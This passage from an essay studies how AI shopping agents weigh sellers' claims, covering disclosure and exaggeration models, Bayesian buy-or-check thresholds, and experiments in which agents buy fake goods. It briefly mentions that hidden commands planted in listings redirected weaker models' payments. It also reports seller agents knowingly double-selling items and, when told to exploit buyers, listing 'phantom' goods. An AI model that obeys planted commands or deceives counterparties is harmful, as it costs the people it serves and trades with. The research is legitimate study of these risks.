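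- The buyer knows that the seller has the information. A reseller may never have looked at the reading, in which case silence tells the buyer much less.
- Disclosure costs almost nothing. If a seller had to pay $30 for a battery test, one whose battery was only slightly better than buyers assumed wouldn't bother.
- Buyers agree on what counts as good news. Some people want a large screen and others want a small one, so an advertisement that omits the screen size isn't necessarily hiding a defect.
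- The buyer can take in everything the seller reveals. In a second version of Milgrom's model the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones.
- The buyer notices the silence and draws the right conclusion from it, and the seller expects this.

A seller can mislead a buyer who has limited attention by choosing which accurate information to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman picked it. A buying agent with time to read every specification is harder to mislead in this way than a person is, and it can ask directly for a missing figure. A seller who never posted the figure may not have thought of it, but one who ignores a direct request for it is more likely to be hiding something.

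People infer less from silence than they should, at least at first. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should show it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

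In fact the senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender said nothing. When the researchers asked senders what they expected receivers to do, their answers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. So the senders hid bad numbers largely because the receivers let them profit from it. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

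Jin and colleagues found this leniency among receivers who got no repeated feedback, which is the usual position of a shopper. Someone who passes over a laptop without a battery reading never learns what the reading was. A buying agent that starts each purchase with no memory of the last may be in a worse position still, unless its developer collects the results and trains it on them. (Whether AI buyers allow for a seller's motives better than people do is a question for experiments on the models themselves.)

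### Exaggeration and the buyers who pay for it

Most advertising falls between economists' models of cheap talk, which assume that lying carries no penalty, and their models of disclosure, which assume that lying is impossible. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik studies sellers who can lie but face a penalty for it. With two co-authors, he has also studied what happens when some buyers believe whatever they read.

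In the simplest model in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, a seller addresses a crowd of buyers and cares about their average response. A share of them, α, is credulous and takes claims literally. The others are sophisticated, meaning that they know the seller's motives and can work out how much the seller exaggerates. The seller wants buyers on average to think the product better than it is by an amount b. The result is a simple formula:

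claim = truth + b/α

Suppose a laptop runs for eight hours on a charge, but the seller wants buyers, on average, to act as if it ran for nine. Then b is one hour.

| Share of buyers who are credulous | Battery life advertised | What credulous buyers believe | What sophisticated buyers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 hours | 9 hours | (none) |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 18 hours | 18 hours | 8 hours |

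Sophisticated buyers subtract the usual exaggeration and arrive at the truth, while credulous buyers overpay. When fewer buyers are credulous, the seller has to exaggerate more to raise buyers' average estimate by an hour, and each credulous buyer does worse. Honest sellers also suffer. If half the buyers are credulous and all other sellers add two hours to their claims, sophisticated buyers will assume that a seller who truthfully advertises eight hours is offering six.

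Sellers exaggerate less when lying hurts them. Kartik and colleagues mention legal penalties, the expense of fabricating evidence, and conscience. In their example with no credulous buyers, if the harm to the seller rises twice as steeply with the size of the lie, exaggeration roughly halves for products well above the minimum quality.

The formula works only if the scale has no upper limit, but nobody would believe a claim of 18 hours for an ordinary laptop. When a scale has a top, as star ratings do, sellers with the best products all claim the top value and buyers can't tell them apart. "New battery" is already the top of its scale, so a seller can only make the claim or not make it. Sophisticated buyers in the model also know exactly how much to subtract from a claim, but a real buying agent would have to estimate this from past purchases.

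Sellers may exaggerate even if no buyer is credulous. In a related version of the model with a single buyer, the seller exaggerates if it merely thinks the buyer might be credulous. A careful buying agent may therefore encounter inflated claims because other agents have a reputation for believing them.

### Honesty depends on the buyers

The share of honest sellers in a market changes with how buyers respond to claims, so an agent can't measure it once and then rely on that figure.

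Suppose a laptop with an old battery sells for $200 if the seller describes it honestly and for $400 if the seller says the battery is new and the buyer accepts the claim. A lie brings in an extra $200 if the buyer accepts it, or $100 on average if only half of buyers do. Sellers also lose something by lying, through refunds, the risk of losing an account, or a bad conscience. Suppose these losses are equivalent to between $0 and $200, spread evenly across sellers. Sellers lie when the expected gain is greater than their own loss, so half of the sellers with old batteries will lie if half of buyers accept the claim, and all of them will lie if all buyers accept it. As before, every seller with a new battery advertises it.

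| Share of buyers who accept the claim | True advertisements, if 80% of batteries are new | True advertisements, if 30% are new |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 89% | 46% |
| 10% | 98% | 81% |

At $400, the laptop is worth buying only if the seller's claim that the battery is new is more likely true than false. If 80% of batteries are new, every buyer can trust the claim by default and still come out ahead on average, even after that trust has led every seller who might lie to do so.

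If 30% of the items are new and every buyer believes the advertisements, 70% of the advertisements are false and believing them loses money. If hardly anyone believes them, most of the lies disappear, and a buyer who starts to believe will do well until others do the same. The market balances when about 43% of buyers believe the claim, at which point half the advertisements are true. These numbers are invented, and real sellers don't adjust so smoothly, but any market where sellers lie more when buyers believe them will show some of this pattern.

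Buyers who refuse at random make lying less profitable, but they harm honest sellers just as much. Buyers do better by checking claims. If an agent asks for the battery reading and then buys from sellers who can show a good one, it accepts false claims less often, which makes lying less tempting, without rejecting more of the true claims that honest sellers rely on.

### When many buyers share one default

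Sellers usually can't tell trusting shoppers from suspicious ones, so a seller who wants the suspicious ones' business has to be fairly honest with everybody. This protects the trusting shoppers, but less so if a large share of buyers are copies of one agent, because nearly all the copies will accept a particular claim or nearly all will reject it.

Frauds that are unprofitable against people can become profitable against AI agents. Suppose a dishonest shop spends $2,000 on a fake listing with convincing photographs and makes $200 from each buyer it fools. It needs ten victims to break even. If one human visitor in 200 falls for the listing, the shop needs 2,000 visitors, and complaints may close it before then. If half of its visitors are copies of an agent that accepts the listing, it needs about 20.

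In the single-buyer version of their model, Kartik and colleagues found that the seller does better the more likely the buyer is to be credulous, and does best when the buyer is certain to be. A seller can rarely be certain that a human stranger is credulous, but can be nearly certain that an AI agent is after trying the claim on a copy of it.

In their model, the average buyer's error is one hour in every row of the table, but only because the seller wants buyers to overestimate the battery by a modest, fixed amount. When everyone is credulous, the seller exaggerates by only that one hour, because there are no sophisticated buyers to make up for. A seller of fake laptops who wants as much money as possible, and who won't be there next month, has no such limit.

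Past honesty is a poor guide to how sellers will behave once agents trust them, which may be the most important consequence for developers. Suppose a company finds that 89% of battery claims in a market are true and reasonably decides that its agents should accept them. If the agents then make up most of the demand, sellers who had avoided lying because half of shoppers were suspicious have a new reason to lie, and the share of true claims falls towards 80%. In the market where only 30% of batteries are new, the same decision would make a modest problem ruinous. Agents still place a tiny share of all orders, so most sellers have had little reason to adapt to them, and measurements made now could easily make default trust look safer than it will be later.

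A single shopper can ignore how their caution affects sellers, because one person doesn't noticeably change how sellers behave. Akerlof described the same problem from the sellers' side, observing that when buyers judge by the average, the rewards for good quality go mostly to sellers as a group. But a company with millions of buying agents can change how the whole market behaves through its choice of default, and its own customers get much of the benefit if sellers become more honest. Its agents don't all need to act alike, either. If they check a random fifth of purchases and report what they find, a seller who has tested one agent still can't know whether the next will look at the battery reading.

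### Reputation, and where it fails

Repeat business gives sellers a reason to be honest. Suppose a lie about a battery brings in an extra $200, and a good name is worth $20 in profit on each later sale. If buyers are sure to discover the lie and stay away afterwards, a seller who expects more than ten further sales loses money by lying. If buyers discover only half of such lies, lying loses money on average only for a seller who expects more than twenty further sales.

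A seller who cheats one buyer can lose sales to others. Akerlof pointed out that brand names let customers retaliate against bad quality by buying less in future, and that American chain restaurants tend to stand on highways between cities. A traveller may never see the same branch again but will pass others, so a bad hamburger at one branch costs the chain sales elsewhere. Buying agents could put the same pressure on very small sellers. Even if a shop's customers never return, the same model may buy from it every day on behalf of different people. If the company behind the model keeps records, the shop is in effect dealing with one regular customer.

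Wanting to seem honest keeps a seller truthful only if buyers eventually find out the truth. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which a seller who cares enough about seeming honest always tells the truth, if buyers get some independent information about what the seller knew. A principal who uses the laptop for a month gets that information about the battery, but not about the workshop's wages.

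New sellers have no record to lose. Some are honest people starting out, and others are dishonest sellers who ruined their old name and opened another account. The easier it is to change names, the more suspicious buyers have to be of every newcomer, so honest newcomers have to accept lower prices or lose sales. An agent that refuses all unknown shops avoids some frauds, but it also protects established sellers from competition, which tends to raise the prices its principal pays. A newcomer can put something else at risk, such as a deposit, and researchers have tried this in a simulated market.

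Sellers who are about to leave are harder to spot, because they may have excellent records. As Kartik and colleagues recount, Joel Sobel also modelled a sender whose interests are opposed to the receiver's and who tells the truth in early rounds so that the receiver will believe a later lie that benefits the sender. Until that lie, the sender's record looks the same as an honest one. An online shop can do this by selling thousands of cheap cables as described and then listing $400 laptops that it doesn't have. A buying agent that sees only the average rating would trust such a shop most on the day it starts to cheat. The agent would do better to check what the ratings were for and to be more careful when a shop suddenly offers goods far more expensive than any it has sold before.

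## How sure should an agent be before it acts on a claim?

A buying agent needs to know roughly how likely a seller's claim is to be true and what its principal would gain or lose by relying on it. It can make good purchases without determining whether the seller is honest.

### The threshold for buying

Let G be the gain from buying if the claim is true, L the loss if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. Buying yields pG − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing yields nothing, so the agent should buy when

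p > L / (G + L)

For the laptop, G and L are both $200, so the threshold is 50%. Suppose an unfamiliar shop asks $400 for a phone that costs $420 at a shop the principal already uses. The principal saves $20 if the unfamiliar shop is real, but loses $400 and still has to buy a phone if it is fake. The threshold is therefore 400/420, or about 95%. An agent that is 90% sure of each seller should buy the laptop but not the unfamiliar shop's phone.

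Doctors use the same rule when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) write the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula rearranged. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, the doctor should give it whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. In their survey of 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. But a model that also counted the regret each physician expected to feel predicted the choices better than the plain formula.

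Principals may also mind a bad purchase more than a missed bargain. If a principal minds losing $200 four times as much as missing out on $200, the agent should be at least 80% sure of the claim before buying the laptop. That preference is reasonable, but the agent should learn it from the principal rather than assume it.

### What an advertisement adds

Suppose 70% of comparable laptops have new batteries. Sellers advertise a new battery for 95% of the laptops that have one (a few forget) and for 60% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 laptops, 700 have new batteries, and sellers advertise 665 of those as having them. They also make the claim falsely about 180 of the other 300. So 665 of the 845 advertisements are true, and reading one should raise the agent's estimate from 70% to about 79%.

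This is an application of *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 70% is 7 to 3:

odds after the claim = odds before × (how often sellers make the claim when it is true ÷ how often they make it when it is false)

The ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, so the claim is weak evidence. If sellers with old batteries also made the claim 95% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 70%, however confident the advertisement sounded.

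In this market, a missing claim is much stronger evidence than a claim. Only 5% of sellers with new batteries don't mention the battery, compared with 40% of sellers with old ones, so a listing that doesn't mention it should lower the estimated chance that the battery is new from 70% to about 23%. An agent that ignored both what sellers wrote and what they left out would buy those laptops too and lose about $110 on each.

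Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, describe a similar problem in politics. A politician who keeps defending party policies that were disasters will also praise the party's one successful policy. A listener who had concluded only that the politician was usually wrong would mistakenly expect to hear that this policy had failed. In their model, a completely biased source supports its own side whatever the truth is, so its praise for that side carries no information, even if the source is an expert. A statement against its own side is more informative. By the same reasoning, a seller who admits that the battery is old is probably telling the truth.

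### Disregard and disbelief again

In the 70% market, an agent that disregards the advertisement buys because the battery is still more likely to be new than old, but an agent that disbelieves it refuses. Refusing would be right only if sellers with old batteries made the claim more than 2.3 times as often as sellers with new ones, which is impossible if 95% of the sellers with new batteries make it.

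Formal models of source reliability differ on what an unreliable source does. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known ones. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, so a hearer who is sure that a source is unreliable disregards it. In Erik Olsson's model, a source can also be *anti-reliable*, tending to state the opposite of the truth, and the hearer should then disbelieve it. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, counts the assumption of random answers as a limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model. It is a limitation for shopping too, because most unreliable sellers say yes whatever the truth is, though this means they are seldom anti-reliable either. Bovens and Hartmann's model can represent such sellers, because it includes a number for how often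 an unreliable source gives a positive answer.

People seem to slide from disregard into disbelief quite easily. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked participants to rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then told them who had made it and asked again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Ratings rose by about 1.8 points on average when the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by about 0.7 when it was unreliable, such as a drug addict. In a second sample they rose by 2.2 and fell by 1.7. If participants had merely disregarded the unreliable sources, their ratings would have stayed where they were. (A rating of how convincing a claim is isn't quite a probability, so some of them may have been marking down the speaker.)

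### Buying, refusing or checking

The agent can also pay to check the claim. The table shows the average result per advertised laptop if a $10 check is always accurate. It also includes a second market, where only 30% of batteries are new and sellers make the claim as often as before.

| | 70% of batteries new | 30% of batteries new |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advertised battery is new | 79% | 40% |
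| Buy because of the claim | +$115 | −$38 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Check for $10, then buy if the battery is new | +$147 | +$71 |
| Most the agent should pay for the check | $43 | $81 |

The agent does best by checking in both markets. In the first, it would buy without a check, so checking prevents the 21% of purchases that would each lose $200. In the second, it would refuse without a check, so checking lets it find the 40% of laptops that are worth buying. A check is most valuable, at $100, when the agent is at the 50% threshold, where buying and refusing are equally good.

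In the second market, an agent refuses to buy whether it disregards the advertisement, disbelieves it, or reaches the correct estimate of 40%. The advertisement doesn't change the right decision in either market. The right decision changes from refusing to buying only where the base rate is between about 39% and 50%.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general rule for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above an upper threshold, and test only if it is between the two. For a purchase with a perfect check that costs c, the lower threshold is c/G and the upper one is 1 − c/L. A $10 check on the laptop is worth paying for if the agent's estimate of the probability that the claim is true is between 5% and 95%. A $50 inspection is worth it only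 between 25% and 75%, so the agent should skip it in the first market and pay for it in the second.

For the phone, a $10 check is worth the money when the agent is between 50% and 97.5% sure of the shop. An agent that is 96% sure would do better to check first, but it is sure enough to buy if it has no way to check.

### Checks that can be wrong

Most checks are imperfect. Suppose the agent asks for a photograph of the battery's charge count. Among sellers who advertise a new battery, 90% of the truthful ones send a convincing photograph, and so do 20% of the untruthful ones, who edit theirs or borrow one. In the first market, a convincing photograph raises the agent's estimate that the battery is new from 79% to 94%, and a missing or unconvincing one lowers it to 32%. The photograph is worth about $18 to the agent in that market, compared with $43 for a perfect check. In the second market,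 it is worth about $49.

The photograph's value falls quickly as faking gets easier. If half of the untruthful sellers can produce a convincing picture, the photograph is worth less than $6 in the first market, so paying $10 for it loses money. If two thirds of them can, it is worth nothing there, because a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does, and the agent should buy the laptop whether or not the photograph arrives.

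### Several claims from one seller

A seller may claim that a battery is new in the title, in the description and again when the agent asks. An agent that treated each repetition as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.6 every time. After five repetitions its estimate would be 96%, and it would skip the $10 check. The correct figure is still about 79%, because a seller who lied in the title will repeat the lie in the chat.

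Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* shows that a second identical reading from the same scientific instrument always adds some support, because random readings would sometimes disagree. Repetition by a seller counts for less, because a dishonest seller has every reason to be consistent. By the paper's formula, a reading from an independent instrument is always better than a second one from the same instrument if an unreliable source would give a positive report more than half the time, as unreliable sellers surely would. The agent should therefore look for someone else who knows about the battery. A reseller who copied the workshop's description isn't an independent source.

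A second, different claim from the same seller can even weaken the evidence provided by the first. Suppose half of all laptops come from thorough workshops, which replace the battery in 40% of machines and, independently, the fan in 40%. Other workshops replace each part in 10% of machines, also independently. Half of sellers report truthfully what the workshop did, and the other half claim every replacement regardless. If a seller claims a new battery, the chance that the laptop came from a thorough workshop rises from 50% to 56%. If the seller then claims a new fan as well, that chance falls to 53%.

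The second claim does harm because truthful sellers seldom have two replacements to report. The chance that the seller is truthful drops from 50% to 20% after one claim and to 8% after both. Bovens and Hartmann found that the effect is most widespread when the source is probably unreliable, unreliable sources usually say yes, and each claim only weakly supports the conclusion. Many product pages meet all three conditions, so an agent that scores listings by adding up their good points tends to overrate the ones that promise the most.

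### Learning which sellers to trust

An agent that deals with a seller repeatedly can revise its trust by waiting to see whether the seller's claims turn out to be true, or by judging whether they fit what it already believes. People do the second at least sometimes. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants thought better of a source who had said something expected. They thought worse of one who had said something surprising, although that result wasn't clear in the second sample.

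Judging a source by how well its reports fit what the agent already believes helped very little in simulations by Merdes and colleagues. Each simulated agent received ten reports on one question from a single source, and the sources ranged from always wrong to always right. All the agents started by expecting about two thirds of reports to be true. Some revised that figure after each report, based on how well the report agreed with their current belief, and one kind never revised it. When the agents started with no view on the question, they all ended up about equally accurate.

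None of those agents recognised a consistent liar. An agent mildly trusted the first lie and took the second as confirmation, and by the tenth it was more confident in both the claim and its source. Giving the agents the true base rate helped some of them, but they still missed many liars. This is a serious risk for buying agents, because a fake shop can easily keep its story consistent.

Scoring sellers on outcomes works better, provided that somebody finds out the outcomes. A simple method starts from the same two-thirds expectation and estimates a seller's reliability as

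(claims found true + 2) / (claims checked + 3)

Under this rule, a seller needs 19 checked claims, all true, before the agent should risk $400 to save $20. One false claim raises the requirement to 40 checked claims. An agent using the rule can't spot a seller who builds up a good record before cheating.

Bovens and Hartmann suggest *calibration* as another way to judge a source. An archaeologist can test a dating technique on objects that have their dates carved into them. Similarly, a buying agent can ask the seller about something the agent already knows, such as the laptop's weight. A correct answer is some evidence that the seller is competent but hardly any evidence that it is honest, because the seller would gain nothing by lying about the weight. The agent learns more by asking about a known weakness, such as a screen that is dim according to the manufacturer's own figures, because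 a seller who says yes to everything will call it bright.

### What suspicion costs

An agent that refuses all 845 laptops advertised in the first market avoids 180 bad purchases, which saves its principals $36,000. It also gives up 665 good purchases that would have gained them $133,000, so refusing them all leaves the principals $97,000 worse off.

Checking also takes time. If there is a one in five chance that someone else buys the laptop while the agent waits for a reply, the average result of checking in the first market falls from $147 to $116, about the same as buying at once. Fees add up if the agent checks every claim in a listing that makes ten, when only one or two affect whether the laptop is worth buying.

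Some checks use the principal's attention instead of money. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask its principal a question only when the answer is expected to improve the decision enough to outweigh the burden of answering. The method is meant for unclear instructions, but the same test works for deciding whether to ask the principal to approve a doubtful seller. A principal who gets a warning about every listing will probably stop reading the warnings.

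Honest new sellers are also at a disadvantage. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they tested can be used to determine how reliable a source is without a record of past success, so the agent has to use the base rate for newcomers to that marketplace. A newcomer whose claims are two-thirds likely to be true can sell the laptop but not the phone, and without sales can never build up 19 true claims. Requests for proof are also a burden, because someone selling a single laptop might get the same request for a photograph from hundreds of agents, most of which will buy elsewhere.

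A company that runs many buying agents has a reason to try new sellers anyway. A small purchase from an unknown shop also tests the shop, and the company can use the result for all its later customers. Such purchases can therefore be worthwhile even if they lose a little money on average.

### Where the numbers come from

All of these figures depend on a base rate that the agent usually has to guess. A bad guess matters little when the agent can check claims cheaply. With the advertising habits assumed here, the perfect $10 check is the best policy for any base rate between about 3% and 92%. A bad guess matters far more when checking is expensive or impossible, as with the workshop's wages.

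Developers can estimate base rates from past cases. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) does this for agents that must decide whether to keep gathering information or commit to an answer. It learns to estimate the starting probabilities from training data and gives them to the model, which then makes better decisions about when to stop. For a buying agent, the training data would have to record which sellers' claims turned out to be true.

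The agent also has to reason well with the numbers it gets. Atkinson (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable language models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a comparison with people in which reasoning models tended towards extreme probabilities and rarely gave middling ones. An agent that puts the probability at 97% when the evidence supports 79% will skip a $10 check that is worth $43.

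Researchers have also tried writing the rule into a prompt. One such prompt, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), tells the model to start from its previous answer and revise it more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. That is sound general advice, but a shopping agent would have to apply it to each claim separately, since the same shop can be reliable about weights and unreliable about batteries.

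A seller's reliability can also change, because sellers lie more when buyers believe them. If every seller with an old battery advertised a new one, the gain from acting on the claim would fall from $115 to $76 in the first market, and the loss would grow from $38 to $84 in the second. The agents' own records may not show the change accurately. If agents check only the claims they already doubt, sellers will look less honest than they are.

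## Do AI agents fall for false listings and fake shops?

The simplest way to test a buying agent's judgement is to put something false on a seller's page and see whether the agent buys. In tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026, some models ignored loud false advertising almost completely, while others readily paid the deceptive sellers. In one simulated market, agents that inspected goods before paying still bought things that didn't exist, because the inspection only returned the seller's own claims.

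These results may also not hold for the next version of a model. Allouah and colleagues found that a 2025 update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which row of a shop's page the model favoured.

### Fake awards and food-poisoning scares

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which every customer and business has an AI agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches, reads the businesses' descriptions, sends them messages, receives priced proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

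The researchers then put false material into some of the descriptions. One version claimed a place in the Michelin Guide and a nomination for a James Beard Award, a leading American restaurant prize. Another boasted of more than 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review from "Sarah M". A third warned customers about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. (Two more versions hid commands to the customer's agent, which often redirected every payment from the weaker models.)

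Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, showed virtually no response to the deceptive tactics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from the first half of 2025, also mostly resisted. With them, the deceptive business typically averaged less than one payment out of a possible three. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did much worse, as did two small models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, both from the summer of 2025. False awards and invented reviews worked particularly well on the two small models.

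GPT-OSS-20B is newer than GPT-4.1, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Size and general ability probably matter at least as much. A company that uses a small model to save money may therefore get a shopping agent that is easier to fool, even if the model is recent.

This experiment tests resistance to distraction more than belief. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, and a Michelin listing provides neither. An agent that followed its instructions would have ignored the award even if it had been genuine. No restaurant lied about its own menu, prices or amenities in any of the three advertising tactics. Such a lie would have been much closer to a laptop seller lying about a battery. A restaurant that falsely listed live music would also have been harder to catch, because the entry would not look like advertising.

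### Taking the first offer

Every model in the Microsoft market strongly preferred the first proposal it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

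An agent that stops at the first offer can't compare it with others, which is one of the easiest ways to catch a false claim. It won't notice that a price is far below everyone else's, or that two other contractors say the job needs a part the first one left out. Stopping there also favors sellers who reply fast, and a dishonest seller can easily do that because it has no stock to look up.

The same habit makes Sonnet 4.5's good result harder to interpret. If an agent pays whichever business answers first, a false award in a description will barely affect its choice, so it will look resistant to deception even if it never evaluated the claim. Bansal and colleagues report both results for Sonnet 4.5, but their payment figures can't show how much of its resistance came from judgement.

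When a search returned 100 businesses rather than three, customers using Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) ended up 65% worse off by the researchers' measure. Customers using GPT-5 (August 2025), which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, ended up 44% worse off, and those using GPT-4o ended up 4% worse off. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact less suitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early and are accepted.

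### Badges, ratings and rewritten descriptions

A seller can also influence an agent with signals that look like other people's opinions. Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of such signals in a mock shop that showed eight real Amazon products at a time. They randomly added tags and varied prices, ratings and review counts across 500 layouts for each kind of product. The table shows how the selection rate changes for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. All three models date from the first half of 2025.

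| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With the badge, a seller could charge 65% more and GPT-4.1 would be as likely to buy. The figure was 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini would buy a $48 mousepad with the badge about as often as a $20 one without it. Doubling the number of reviews offset a price rise of 17% to 37%, depending on the model.

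The agents had some reason to trust the badges. On a real marketplace the platform awards them, and a buyer who knows nothing else about eight mousepads can reasonably follow its advice. The agents couldn't have known that the researchers had assigned the badges at random. But the figures show how much a seller could gain from a convincing fake. A fraudulent shop controls its entire page and can give itself any badge, rating or number of reviews. The badges still worked when the agents received only a plain text list, so a seller wouldn't need good graphics. A single mock marketplace can't show whether the agents would trust a badge less on an unknown shop's own site.

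When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and put price first, the badge lost much of its effect. An agent seems to rely less on other people's endorsements when its principal gives it a clear goal.

Some tags made the agents less likely to buy. The "Sponsored" tag truthfully discloses that the seller paid for the product's position, and it made all three models slightly less likely to choose the product. A tag warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it lowered the chance that Gemini 2.5 Flash would select the product from 10% to about 7%.

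Rewriting a product's description raised its share of purchases by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. In three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the effect was large. The share rose by 22 points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was shopping, and by 24 points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. The AI system that rewrote the descriptions was told not to invent features and made only one attempt.

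### Buying goods that don't exist

False advertising matters most when it concerns the goods themselves. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, tested this in a simulated second-hand marketplace where 100 agents bought from and sold to one another, and could also chat and haggle. After 30 simulated days the researchers saved the state of the market. They then gave 20 of the agents to a different model for another week, while the other 80 carried on as before. They ran that week once with ordinary instructions, which required honesty, and again with added instructions to exploit other traders by, for example, overstating an item's condition or listing things the seller didn't own. (A further version put the agents under deadlines.)

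The table shows the share of these sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller said. GPT-5.5 and the two GPT-5.4 models date from March and April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026, and GPT-OSS-120B from August 2025.

| Model acting as seller | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
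| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Most of the bad sales under ordinary instructions involved no lie about the product. In 126 of 141 cases, the seller had owned the item but had already sold it to someone else. One GPT-5.5 agent promised the same tablet to two buyers, who would have found nothing wrong with the listing. The agent noted in its reasoning that a double sale would be a problem, but completed its side of both deals.

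False claims became much more common under the instructions to exploit. Of the 370 bad sales, 73 involved items the seller had never had, and 171 involved an overstated condition. GPT-5.4 accounts for a large part of the increase. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, perhaps because its instructions still included the ordinary requirement to be honest.

The buyers had inspected the goods before confirming in 356 of those 370 sales. The inspections didn't protect them because the inspection tool returned a quality figure stored with the listing. If the seller had no matching item, the simulator picked a figure from the range the seller had claimed. All but 39 of the 16,396 inspections agreed with the listing. One GPT-OSS-120B agent advertised a like-new Dyson vacuum cleaner while calling it "phantom" in its reasoning. A buyer offered $150 in cash for it and then inspected it.

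These buyers had good reason to think the inspection was independent of the seller, because their instructions described it as a way to see the condition that the platform had on record. It would therefore be unfair to call them credulous. But the inspection was much like asking the seller a second time, whereas someone who met the seller in person would have noticed that there was no vacuum cleaner.

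The agents usually cancelled a deal when an inspection contradicted the listing. In the week with exploitative instructions, inspections contradicted the listing in 38 deals, and the buyers cancelled 31 of them and went ahead with six. The sample is small, but it suggests that these agents' main problem was a lack of good evidence rather than an unwillingness to use it.

Wang and colleagues also calculated that if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused, only 14 of the 370 bad sales would have gone through, all of them for shipped goods that the buyer couldn't inspect. This probably overestimates how often buyers would refuse. If they had gone ahead as often as they did in the 38 contradicted deals, about 70 bad sales would have gone through, or 6% of all the deals agreed with these sellers.

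Better inspections would also have removed most of the reward for cheating. Sellers averaged about $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under instructions to exploit, and most of the extra came from selling goods they had never held. If inspections had worked perfectly, the averages would have been $17.65 and $18.18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

False claims about reputation had no visible effect. In the three original 30-day markets, agents sent other traders 282 claims about ratings or past sales that the platform's records didn't support. A GPT-5 model read the exchanges and found no case in which the other trader relied on one. This may be because traders could look up each other's profiles. But a model reading messages could easily miss a buyer who was reassured by a false claim and didn't say so.

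### Fake deals and fake shops in late 2026

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models Christmas shopping a total of 6,156 times. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of attempts, the other eight bought the fake about 42% of the time on average.

The difference between models is more useful to a shopper than the average, since most people will use only one agent. The Microsoft experiment found a similar difference, with some models resisting almost completely and others not. The 37% figure is harder to apply elsewhere. Thousands of attempts make it precise for the deal being tested, but we can't infer from them how the same agents would treat a different fake, or a less obvious one of the kind a fraudster would presumably try to make.

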